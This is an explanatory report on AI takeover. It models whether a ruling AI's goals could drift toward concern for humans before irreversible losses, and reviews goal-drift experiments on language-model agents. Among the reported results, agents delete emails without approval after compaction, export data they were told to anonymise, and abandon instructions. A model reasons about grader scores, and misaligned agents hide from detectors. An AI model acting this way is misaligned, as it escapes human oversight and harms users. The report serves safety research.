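# Would a Victorious AI's Goals Change in Time to Help Humans? Goal Drift and Irreversible Change on Earth

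## The question and how to compare the two speeds

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world against their builders' intentions. Much of the writing on the subject is about how likely a takeover is and how to prevent it, and less is about what would happen afterwards. An AI system's goals can change, so an AI that took power with no interest in people might come to value them later. Whether that would help anyone depends on who is still alive by then and what the AI has done to the planet.

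Whether a change in a victorious AI's goals would help humans depends on how fast its goals change compared with how fast the things worth saving disappear. Suppose an AI that runs factories and laboratories takes over every government, army and power grid. It has nothing against people, but its goal is more industry, and it begins to cover the land with power plants and machines. It also keeps rewriting parts of itself, and after thirty years one rewrite happens to give it some concern for humans. If two billion people still live in places the factories have not reached, the AI can protect them and give back some land, but the same change helps nobody if the last person died in the fourth year.

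### Terms

*Takeover* means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, with no human group controlling them. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Both definitions follow *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The post excludes cases where AIs buy power from people through deals that the AIs then largely honour. Neither definition requires the AI to be hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified objective can produce catastrophic behaviour without any malice.

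In experimental work, *goal drift* has a narrow meaning. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it for an agent's tendency to move away over time from the goal in its instructions. In a stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept their goal under pressure but often picked up the drift of weaker agents. An AI that rules the world may have no instructions to drift from, so here the term covers any change over time in what an AI system pursues, whether or not anyone, including the AI itself, chose the change.

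A *helpful change* is a change in the ruling AI's goals that makes it protect or restore people. Not all drift is helpful. If an AI's goal changes from making steel to finding prime numbers, it has drifted, but people are no better off. *Lock-in* is the opposite of easy drift. It is a state in which the goals that govern the world are very likely to last for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could keep their values, dates lock-in to the moment when the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much smaller.

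*Disempowerment* means that people are alive but can no longer influence what happens to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

An *irreversible change* is one that nobody can undo, either because the necessary information is gone or because the repair would take longer than anyone affected could wait. The second condition depends on who is waiting. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, also ties irreversibility to a timescale. It calls a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the period that matters. For example, the IPCC reports that between 15 and 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. No living person could wait that long, but a ruling AI could, or it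 could build machines to remove the gas sooner. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a failure to recover by some date does not establish permanence, and that a claim of irreversible loss has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

### Four losses with different deadlines

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. A slightly different division works better for a question about timing, because the same helpful change can come too late for some losses and early enough for others.

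The people now alive have the shortest deadline, and it differs for each person. A change in the tenth year saves only those who have survived until then. Even if the AI killed nobody, the limit would be roughly a century, since everyone alive at the takeover would grow old and die unless medicine improved a great deal. Redwood Research also counts it as a death if an AI alters someone's mind without informed consent so heavily that a very different person results.

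A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and people live in many places and under very different conditions. A surviving group might be too small or too damaged to have children, which could lead to extinction but is not the same thing. In its own estimates, Redwood Research defines extinction as the death of every human being within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that rebuilding institutions cannot reverse extinction, so help has to come before it happens.

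By definition, people lose effectively all their power in the takeover itself, so the deadline for human power and resources is the last date on which an AI with new goals could still return some of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, since an economy and a state that no longer need human work have little reason to serve human beings. But their argument is about what people could win back by their own efforts. An AI ruler whose goals had changed could return land, energy and authority, as long as there were still people to receive them and the AI had not used them up.

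Earth could become uninhabitable before humans die out, or long after. Redwood Research describes an AI with a very weak interest in human survival that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter. This could happen because a shelter would take fewer of the AI's resources than sparing the planet. An AI could also kill everyone during its takeover, build little afterwards, and leave the forests standing.

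### The simplest model

A first comparison of the two speeds needs three numbers. Goal changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. A share q of them are helpful. The loss comes T years after the takeover. Then:

chance of help in time = 1 − exp(−qrT)

Here exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The formula is based on the Poisson process, the standard model of events that arrive independently at a steady average rate. It follows from two results in *Poisson Processes*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare. First, if events arrive at rate r and each has an independent probability q of being of a certain kind, then events of that kind form a Poisson process with rate qr. Second, a process with rate λ has probability exp(−λz) of producing no events in z years. Setting λ = qr and z = T gives exp(−qrT), the chance that no helpful change comes before the loss.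 Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one helpful change in that time.

Suppose the ruling AI's goals change once every ten years on average, and a tenth of the changes help people. Helpful changes then come at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If the loss comes after 5 years, qrT is 0.05 and the chance of help in time is about 5%. If it comes after 500 years, qrT is 5 and the chance is about 99%. The chance is 50% if the loss comes after about 69 years. The rate of change and the share of helpful changes are only illustrations, since nobody has observed an AI in power.

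This kind of model has a precedent in philosophy, in Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which examines whether anything people do now can predictably affect the far future. Tarsney assumes that events which wipe out the effect of an earlier action arrive at a constant rate r, so the probability that the world still depends on its starting state after t years is exp(−rt). In Tarsney's main example, such events threaten a good state, the survival of civilisation. The same arithmetic applies after a takeover, when one would want such events to end a bad state.

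Real losses do not keep to a timetable. If the loss also arrives at random, at a rate of k a year, the chance that a helpful change comes first is:

qr / (qr + k)

This follows from merging the two processes into one stream. Each arrival is a helpful change with probability qr/(qr + k) and the loss otherwise, and only the first arrival matters. If the average wait for the loss is 5 years, k is 0.2 and the chance that a helpful change comes first is again about 5%. If the average wait is 500 years, k is 0.002 and the chance is 83%, lower than the 99% for a loss with a fixed date. The difference comes from cases in which the loss occurs in the first few decades, before a helpful change has had much time to arrive.

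### What the model leaves out

The formula counts every helpful change as help, but a change helps people only if it reaches the systems in control, it lasts, and the AI acts on it. If an AI regime consists of millions of copies, a new concern for people in one copy may alter nothing. Suppose half of the helpful changes reach the systems in control, half of those last, and the AI acts on half of the ones that last. The effective q then falls from 10% to 1.25%, and the chance of help within 500 years from 99% to 46%.

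The requirement that a change should last is harder to meet than it looks, because an AI whose goals change easily can lose its concern for people again. If each change in the worked example were independent of the last, with a one in ten chance of producing goals that favour people, a favourable period would last about 11 years on average, and over the long run the AI would have such goals only a tenth of the time. Eleven years might be long enough to move survivors to safety, or for the AI to lock in its new goals, which in this case would be good for people.

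The rate r may fall over time. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a dominant institution would not need to be perfectly stable from the start. It could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to become more stable. An AI that sets out to preserve its goals may therefore be easiest to change early on. When r varies, the formula uses the total number of changes expected by the time of the loss instead of rT. The last column of the table assumes that r starts at one change per ten years and halves every decade, with the other assumptions the same as in the worked example.

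| Years until the loss | Loss on a fixed date | Loss at random, with this average wait | Fixed date, r halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 33% | 13% |
| 500 | 99% | 83% | 13% |

A falling r makes little difference when the deadline is short, but it matters a lot when the deadline is long, because the chance of help levels off at about 13% no matter how many centuries people hold out.

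Not knowing r has a similar effect. In a Poisson process, the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on how long someone has already waited, so after a century without a change it is the same as at the start. The MIT chapter contrasts this with a bus that often breaks down, where having waited fifteen minutes may mean that the rest of the wait will be very long. An AI's goals could be like that bus. Suppose they are equally likely to change once every five years on average or never to change. The average rate is still one in ten years, but the chance of help within 500 years is now about 50%, because in half of the cases the goals never change. Tarsney mostly uses a constant rate, but also considers uncertainty about the rate and finds that it introduces a form of time dependence.

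The model also treats goal changes as sudden jumps. If they instead happen gradually, and goals take at least twenty years to move from indifference to concern, the chance of help within five years is zero.

Finally, r and T may depend on each other. Drift may follow the AI's *operating time*, meaning how long or how much the system has run, more closely than calendar time. Faster computers would then bring more goal changes per year, but they might also speed up the automated industry that uses up the planet. If r rises tenfold while T shrinks to a tenth, the product rT and the chance of help stay the same. The chance improves only if r grows by a larger factor than T shrinks. Both processes could also slow down together. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the extreme possibility of an institution that halts technological progress to keep its values from shifting. Such a regime would have a very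 low r and perhaps a very long T, since it might also stop expanding.

### The unknown share of helpful changes

Nobody knows q, and it may differ among the four losses because preventing them takes different amounts of concern. Redwood Research argues that an extremely small motivation to keep people alive could be enough to save them from the side effects of industrial growth, where sparing them takes few resources. It would probably not be enough to stop an AI from killing people to make its takeover succeed. A faint new concern might therefore help with only some of the losses. It would not necessarily extend to preserving the Earth, which Redwood Research expects to take more resources than keeping people alive, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AIs could eventually reach.

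There is reason to think that q is small. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, argues that most ways an AI's preferences could be slightly human-like would not give people even a slightly good future. It gives the example of a superintelligence that has nearly all human values but lacks a taste for novelty. The argument is about an AI's initial goals, but it also applies to later ones, because a change towards more human-like goals may still not give people what they need.

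We can study timing without knowing q by calculating how large q would have to be for help to have even odds of coming in time. At one goal change per ten years and a deadline of 500 years, about 1.4% of changes would have to be helpful. At a deadline of 5 years, no value of q is large enough, because even if every change favoured people, the chance of one coming in time would be only 39%.

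## Goal drift measured in language-model agents

The closest thing to a measurement of how fast an AI's goals change comes from experiments on language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to work through a task over many steps. In these experiments, the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed. Only its context changes, meaning its instructions and the growing record of what it has read, written and done since it started. An AI that also rewrote itself could drift in other ways.

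### The stock-trading experiment

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (May 2025) uses a stock-trading simulation in which an agent manages a portfolio at an invented hedge fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent reads growth forecasts, looks up emissions and buys or sells shares. It cannot pursue both goals because the fast-growing companies are also the ones with high emissions.

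The pressure comes from messages inside the simulation. An agent whose goal is to cut emissions reads that rival funds have dropped their environmental rules and prospered, and gets emails from pension funds worried about paying their retirees. It also gets unrelated technical questions as distractions. Once it starts to give way, it reads news articles praising the fund's new direction. None of the messages includes an instruction to change its goal. Appeals to helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

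In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal, maximising profits until the fund held $5 billion. It then had to notice by itself that the fund had reached that sum, switch to cutting emissions and sell the polluting stocks. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. The researchers were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI comes to treat a means, such as making money, as its final goal.

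They measured drift with two scores from 0 to 1. The score for drift through action is the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The score for drift through inaction applies only after a switch of goals. It measures how much more of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks at the end of the test run than at the end of an undisturbed run. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

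All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was lower emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A firmer prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of this drift.

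The firmer prompt did not reliably prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, or about 15,000 tokens (a token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word). Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought a wrong stock in 240 runs, some of them longer than 100,000 tokens, and its only lapses were small failures to sell. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal, and the answers largely matched the scores. Sonnet always named the goal it had been given, while GPT-4o mini usually named a different or mixed goal after facing both a switch and pressure.

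### Why the agents drifted

Agents may drift partly because the instruction lies further and further back in the context. To test this, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents then drifted much less, except for Haiku's failures to sell, so length alone explains little of the drift.

They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies and tool calls with random strings. An agent that continued the pattern would produce more nonsense and fail to trade, and agents did this more often as the number of nonsense examples grew. The models most prone to this were the ones that had drifted most in the original test. For drift through inaction, the correlation between the two tests was between 0.81 and 0.89 for the three models that drifted, compared with 0.34 to 0.77 for the repeated token. But each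 correlation rests on five data points and most are not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive".

Two further tests also suggest that the drift came from the record of past behaviour. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, and Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's record. When the researchers cleared the context after the temporary phase but left the portfolio unchanged, lengthening that phase no longer increased drift significantly.

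### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift*, from March 2026, repeated the experiment with seven newer models or variants, including some "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they act. It used a slightly different score, which was 0 if all the money was in the right stocks, 0.5 for an even split, and 1 if it was all in the wrong ones, so an agent could return to zero by correcting its mistakes. Over 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions, all seven kept their profit goal with almost no drift. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

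The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. They had the correct system prompt, the full record of the weaker agent's work and ten steps to recover. In a second takeover test, the record also contained a 32-step temporary phase. In a third test, which used no weaker agent, the model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to lowering emissions.

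| Model | After GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure | After GPT-4o mini's 32-step goal switch | After an edit to its own system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | recovered | recovered | followed the new goal |
| GPT-5 mini | recovered | no consistent full recovery | followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | knew the goal, recovered only partly | no consistent full recovery | followed the new goal |
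| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | knew the goal, recovered only partly | no consistent full recovery | followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | adopted the drift | no consistent full recovery | followed the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | adopted some drift | no consistent full recovery | kept to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | adopted the drift | no consistent full recovery | kept to the old goal |

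In many of the second test's failures, the agents named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

The researchers suspected that models which strongly prefer the system prompt to later messages would resist drift better, but the link was weak. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT-5 models in obeying the system prompt over a contradictory user message, yet it readily inherited drift. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent did little more than sort a queue, and had to put insured patients first while news of deaths and complaints came in. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift there after taking over from an agent under pressure.

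### Drift towards trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of goals in which one was obviously closer to what the models had learned to value, unlike the goals in the trading task. The agents completed 12 programming requests under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite.

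GPT-5 mini, which had held its goal well in the trading task, committed no violations at first when the instruction put efficiency above security, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction in every run. In the reverse case, where the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, it showed no comparable drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up instructions that conflicted with privacy or security more readily than instructions that protected them, though it rarely broke any without pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite on privacy, and under pressure it exported personal data that it had been told to anonymise.

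A model that resists drift in one task may still drift in another, and the direction of drift is not random. An apparent change of goal may be a preference learned in training overriding an instruction. The tests covered only three pairs of values, in small and somewhat contrived code bases.

### Longer runs

When an agent's context is nearly full, its software usually has the model write a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through many such summaries in tasks lasting hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth. The average number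 missing per summary was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The main task survived summarizing much better than the rules did. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, more frequent summaries made no measurable difference to performance. The agents could reread their own files to see what they were building, but the rules existed only in the context. Cheating in these runs started before the first summary, so losing a rule does not explain when it began.

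In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent followed this rule in all 100 sessions until compaction, when a summary replaced the earlier conversation. It then deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. This rose to over 90% when the researchers' software attached a separate list of rules to each summary.

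Tests that last for weeks are rarer. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days, with identical rules against theft, violence and arson. No agent broke these rules in the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3 Flash, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout. With Grok 4.1 Fast, they rose quickly until every agent was dead, within four days. A town with a mixture of models had an early burst of crime that then levelled off, and some of its agents behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town. The agents had roles rather than a single assigned goal, so the results concern rule-breaking more than goal drift.

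### From tokens to calendar time

At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, an agent would take about 33 minutes to write 100,000 tokens. The runs in the trading experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its goal so well therefore correspond to about half an hour of continuous work. The writing itself would have taken less time, because the experiment's token counts include text that the agent only read.

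| Assumed way of working | Time to reach 100,000 tokens | Tokens in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wakes once a day and writes 5,000 tokens | 20 days | 1.8 million |
| 50 tokens a second without a break | 33 minutes | 1.6 billion |
| 1,000 tokens a second without a break | 100 seconds | 32 billion |
| A million copies, each at 50 tokens a second | 33 minutes for each copy | 1.6 quadrillion in total |

The first row is plausible. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment built from weeks of replayed real-world data, is designed for agents that stay idle most of the time and activate when something needs attention. Such an agent can operate for less time in a month of service than a busy agent does in an hour.

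It is tempting to take the drift in a 33-minute run and multiply it by the 16,000 such runs that fit into a year. That would be a mistake if each run starts from a fresh context, because drift that exists only in the old context disappears with it. Drift may also level off within a run. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the word predictions of three small or medium-sized open models moved away from those of a stronger model that served as a reference. They fitted the change from one turn to the next with a simple equation:

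change in drift = a + b × current drift

If b is negative, drift settles at −a/b. With a = 2 and b = −0.5, for example, drift that starts at 0 goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 and approaches 4. The measured drift fluctuated around stable levels like this, and reminders of the goal lowered these levels, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model. But the conversations had only about ten turns, so they are weak evidence about months of operation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, with drift that speeds up over hundreds of interactions, but those figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of real agents.

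Drift outlasts a context window mainly through summaries. An agent that generates 50 tokens a second and summarises its work every 160,000 tokens will write ten summaries in about nine hours. Salle and colleagues found that about two of the three rules were gone after ten summaries. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule seldom comes back.

Running more copies in parallel is different from running one copy for longer. It makes a rare lapse more likely in at least one copy, but not necessarily in the system as a whole. Suppose each of eleven copies has a 1% chance of drifting in a given run, and they decide by majority vote. If they drift independently, the chance that at least six have drifted at once is about one in two billion. But copies that read each other's records would not be independent, and inherited drift could spread among them.

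### From test agents to a ruling AI

All of these experiments measured departures from an instruction. They did not measure change in a system's own values, and could hardly have done so because the models' weights were fixed. A ruling AI without instructions would presumably act on goals it acquired in training. The coding results are, if anything, evidence that such goals would be stable, since GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up their instructions more easily than their trained values.

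This kind of drift could help people if a ruling AI worked from a written plan, such as expanding industry, but retained some concern for humans from its training. Over a long period of operation, that concern might override the plan. But the pressure in the experiments came from messages designed to appeal to the competing value, and survivors of a takeover might have no way to send such messages. The AI's context would mostly contain its own record of treating people as unimportant. If drift comes from continuing the patterns in the context, that record would tend to keep the AI on its course, much as Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after their instructions had changed.

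Compaction could even make things worse for people. Suppose the AI's main task is industrial growth, with a side rule to leave inhabited valleys alone. Evidence from long runs suggests that the task would probably survive compaction but the rule might not. A competent AI that wanted to keep the rule could easily do so by storing it in a separate list.

Drift rates also seem to fall as models improve. Three of the four models in the 2025 trading study drifted badly after a goal switch, while all but one of the models in the 2026 trading study kept to their goals under ordinary pressure. If this trend continued, an AI capable of taking over the world would drift very little in this way. But the trend is uncertain. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of test methods, notes that safety under pressure does not reliably improve from one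 generation of models to the next, and that there is still no standard criterion for goal drift. Some agents in the 2026 trading study also showed signs of recognising that they were being tested.

These results don't give a value for r, the rate of goal change in the timing formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without a wrong purchase are compatible with a true chance of up to about 1.2% per run, even if the runs were independent. At that rate, an agent that completed 43 such runs a day would lapse about every two days, although each lapse might last only until its context ended. The rate in the earlier worked example, one lasting change every ten years, is about one in 158,000 runs of 33 minutes. Researchers would need about 470,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one such change.

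## Goal drift in AI systems that are repeatedly modified

An AI that stayed in power for decades would probably retrain itself, build successors and store new memories, and each of these modifications could change its goals. Drift within one context can disappear when the context ends, but a change in weights or stored memories can affect everything the system does afterwards. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) asked in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* whether such modifications gradually wear away an AI's goals.

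### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The first part of their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. The second, stronger part is that this happens even if the developers keep selecting for systems that look aligned, as long as their tests are imperfect and never improve.

Clymer and colleagues imagine an agent with a long-term memory. Its attitudes shift as memories build up, sometimes because it has deliberately reconsidered its values and sometimes for reasons it can't identify. The developers correct every case that their lie detectors pick up, but the cases that the detectors miss remain, so hidden misalignment becomes more common with each round.

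One argument for the hypothesis compares misalignment to entropy. A warm pot in a cold room cools down because heat can spread through the room in far more ways than it can stay in the pot. An aligned AI is also in a very specific state, and random changes to its weights or memory would tend to move it out. In this analogy, the developers' selection is a burner that can keep the pot warm, but only until the gas runs out.

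Clymer and colleagues use an analogy with reinforcement learning to explain why selection might stop working. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce outputs that get high scores. If a fixed program does the scoring, the model eventually learns to exploit flaws in the program, for example by using words like "wedding" that happen to score well. Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps. Random drift might similarly lead AI systems to exploit flaws in a fixed set of alignment tests.

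They then raise an objection to their own argument. To escape correction, an AI has to be misaligned and also good at hiding it, which is a very specific state too. Something has to explain why drift would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment and not the other way. One candidate is the *counting argument*, according to which far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. It makes three claims about the space of all possible settings of a model's weights:

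- The regions of hidden misalignment are, taken together, much larger than the regions of alignment.
- Paths connect the two along which the model keeps performing well in training, so training doesn't block the way.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no test of any of these claims, and the indirect evidence was mixed. They cite two pieces of evidence for the hypothesis, the stock-trading experiments and a finding that further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. Their evidence against it includes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. If the hypothesis were correct, this model should be much more misaligned than others, but its written reasoning looked mostly benign. Most known misbehaviour also resembled characters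 from the training text or habits that training had rewarded, rather than goals that a model had found by chance.

Clymer and colleagues ran a small test of the first part of the hypothesis. They trained two models further on ordinary instructions that neither favoured nor discouraged alignment, then gave the models emails that presented a choice between following the law and protecting themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini behaved worse for a while and then improved, which does not fit steady drift. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, but thought it too early to say whether it would hold for more powerful ones.

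### A simulated population of agents

Even if drift occurs, it may be too slow to matter. To study its speed, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents. All of them start out aligned, and each has two randomly chosen attributes. Its drift probability is the chance that it becomes misaligned in any one step. Its detectability is either 1, in which case the developers always catch it once it is misaligned, or 0, in which case they never do. Each step has three parts:

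1. Every aligned agent becomes misaligned with its own drift probability.
2. The developers remove all misaligned agents whose detectability is 1.
3. New aligned agents take their places, with attributes drawn from the values present in the population at that point.

Drift was surprisingly slow, because the expected time until an agent drifts grew linearly with the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly soon disappear, and their replacements resemble the agents that lasted. But ten steps are only enough to weed out agents that tend to drift within about ten steps. An agent that drifts once in a thousand steps still looks just like one that never drifts. So after 10 steps, most of the remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20.

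As a result, alignment falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, dropping by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. If the agents present at step 10 take about 10 steps to drift, many will have drifted by step 20. The agents present at step 20 take about 20 steps to drift, so a similar loss takes until step 40, and the next one until step 80.

A simplified version of the model shows the arithmetic. Suppose that drift probabilities initially range evenly from 0 to 1, that one drift in a hundred escapes detection, and that all replacements are copies of agents that are still aligned. An agent with drift probability p has a chance of (1 − p)^t of lasting t steps, so low values of p become more common. The average drift probability among the aligned agents after t steps is then:

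1 / (t + 2)

It falls from 50% at the start to about 8% after 10 steps and 1% after 100. The number of hidden misaligned agents grows roughly in proportion to the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows logarithmically. The table also shows results for two other starting distributions.

| Drift probabilities at the start | Average after 100 steps | Hidden misaligned agents after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
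|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| From 0 to 1, but low values are rare (frequency proportional to p) | 1.9% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Evenly from 0.05 to 1 | 5.9% | 2% | 9% | 43% |

In the first two rows, each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about the same share of hidden misaligned agents, but the added share is twice as large when slow drifters are rare. In the third row, even the most stable agents drift once in 20 steps on average. Soon there are no slower-drifting agents left to select, and hidden misalignment keeps building up.

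The original simulation was just as sensitive to the starting distribution. In the first run, many agents had a drift probability near zero. With a different distribution, the expected drift time still grew linearly but more slowly, so more misalignment became undetectable before drift slowed. Clymer and colleagues concluded that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast.

### The same selection under a ruling AI

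Clymer and colleagues had human developers in mind, so applying their model to an AI that has already taken power is an extrapolation. But the mechanism does not depend on who does the selecting or which goals they favour. If a ruling AI runs millions of copies of itself and removes those that depart from its goals, the remaining copies will increasingly be those whose goals drift slowly. This would happen even if the AI only meant to remove disobedient copies.

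A falling rate of change can greatly reduce the chance of help. In the earlier worked example, goals changed once every ten years on average and a tenth of the changes helped people. If the rate starts at that level but falls as it does in the simulation, to 1/(10 + t) a year after t years, the expected number of changes by year T is ln(1 + T/10). The chance of a helpful change is then 4% within 5 years, 16% within 50 and 33% within 500, compared with 5%, 39% and 99% at a constant rate. It reaches 50% after about 10,000 years, instead of 69.

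These figures are optimistic because the AI would also remove copies whose changes would help humans. A copy that openly began to care about people would not survive the next check. One that hid its concern might survive, but it would have to keep behaving much like the others.

Clymer and colleagues compare AI agents to the citizens of an authoritarian country who turn into rebels about once a decade. The regime spends 10% of national income on finding rebels, scans people's brains as they leave home, and stages fights in the streets to catch anyone who joins in. Religions and ideologies with much weaker defences have survived, so the country might well stay loyal. Clymer and colleagues offer this as a reason to think alignment could last, but it is an equally good reason to think a ruling AI's bad goals could last.

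The counting argument gives little reason for hope either. If it is right, random modifications would move a ruling AI away from its original goals, because most possible goals differ from those. Most of these other goals would leave people out too, so in the timing formula r would be high but q would be low.

The model might not fit a ruling AI, however. Selection needs variation, and exact copies of one system may hardly differ in how easily they drift. The simulation also assumes that the standard for removal never changes, but the copies that do the checking may drift too. If all the copies' idea of the correct goal shifted together, removing the outliers would keep the copies in agreement without preserving the original goal. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, describes a small-scale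 case in which a system revised both its skills and the metric that judged them. Without fixed reference points, the metric for written reports eventually passed almost everything. A ruling AI could guard against this by keeping an unchanging record of its goals.

A ruling AI might also retrain deviating copies instead of removing them. Clymer and colleagues studied this kind of correction with a second toy model, which tracks only four numbers: a system's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability and a good detector reading, while small random changes sometimes reduce alignment. Each time the detector reports a problem, training restores some alignment but also makes the detector a little less reliable. They compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery surface, where each blow drives the nail in but also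 pushes the box further away. In the model, alignment eventually collapses unless fooling the detector also makes the system worse at its work. A ruling AI that relied on retraining might likewise make its own checks less reliable, and hidden changes of all kinds could then accumulate.

### Changes with a direction

Training pushes a system in particular directions, whereas the entropy analogy treats modifications as random. One reader of Clymer and colleagues' post objected that an AI has not drifted if it becomes misaligned because its developers rewarded it only for completing tasks, since it has learned what they taught it. This report uses a broader definition of goal drift that includes such changes, and their direction matters a great deal for people.

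Training can even change traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how much, and arrived at the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in a model's outputs, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

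Here, s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and an update makes the flattering answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, even if the reward has nothing to do with flattery.

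They tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's suggestion, but only correct answers earned a reward. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related equation from population genetics. The developers fitted one constant on a single training run, then used the equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

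Larger models may also change in a consistent direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites evidence that, as training went on, a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned more and more about how a grader would score it. According to the paper, this happens because paying attention to the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward.

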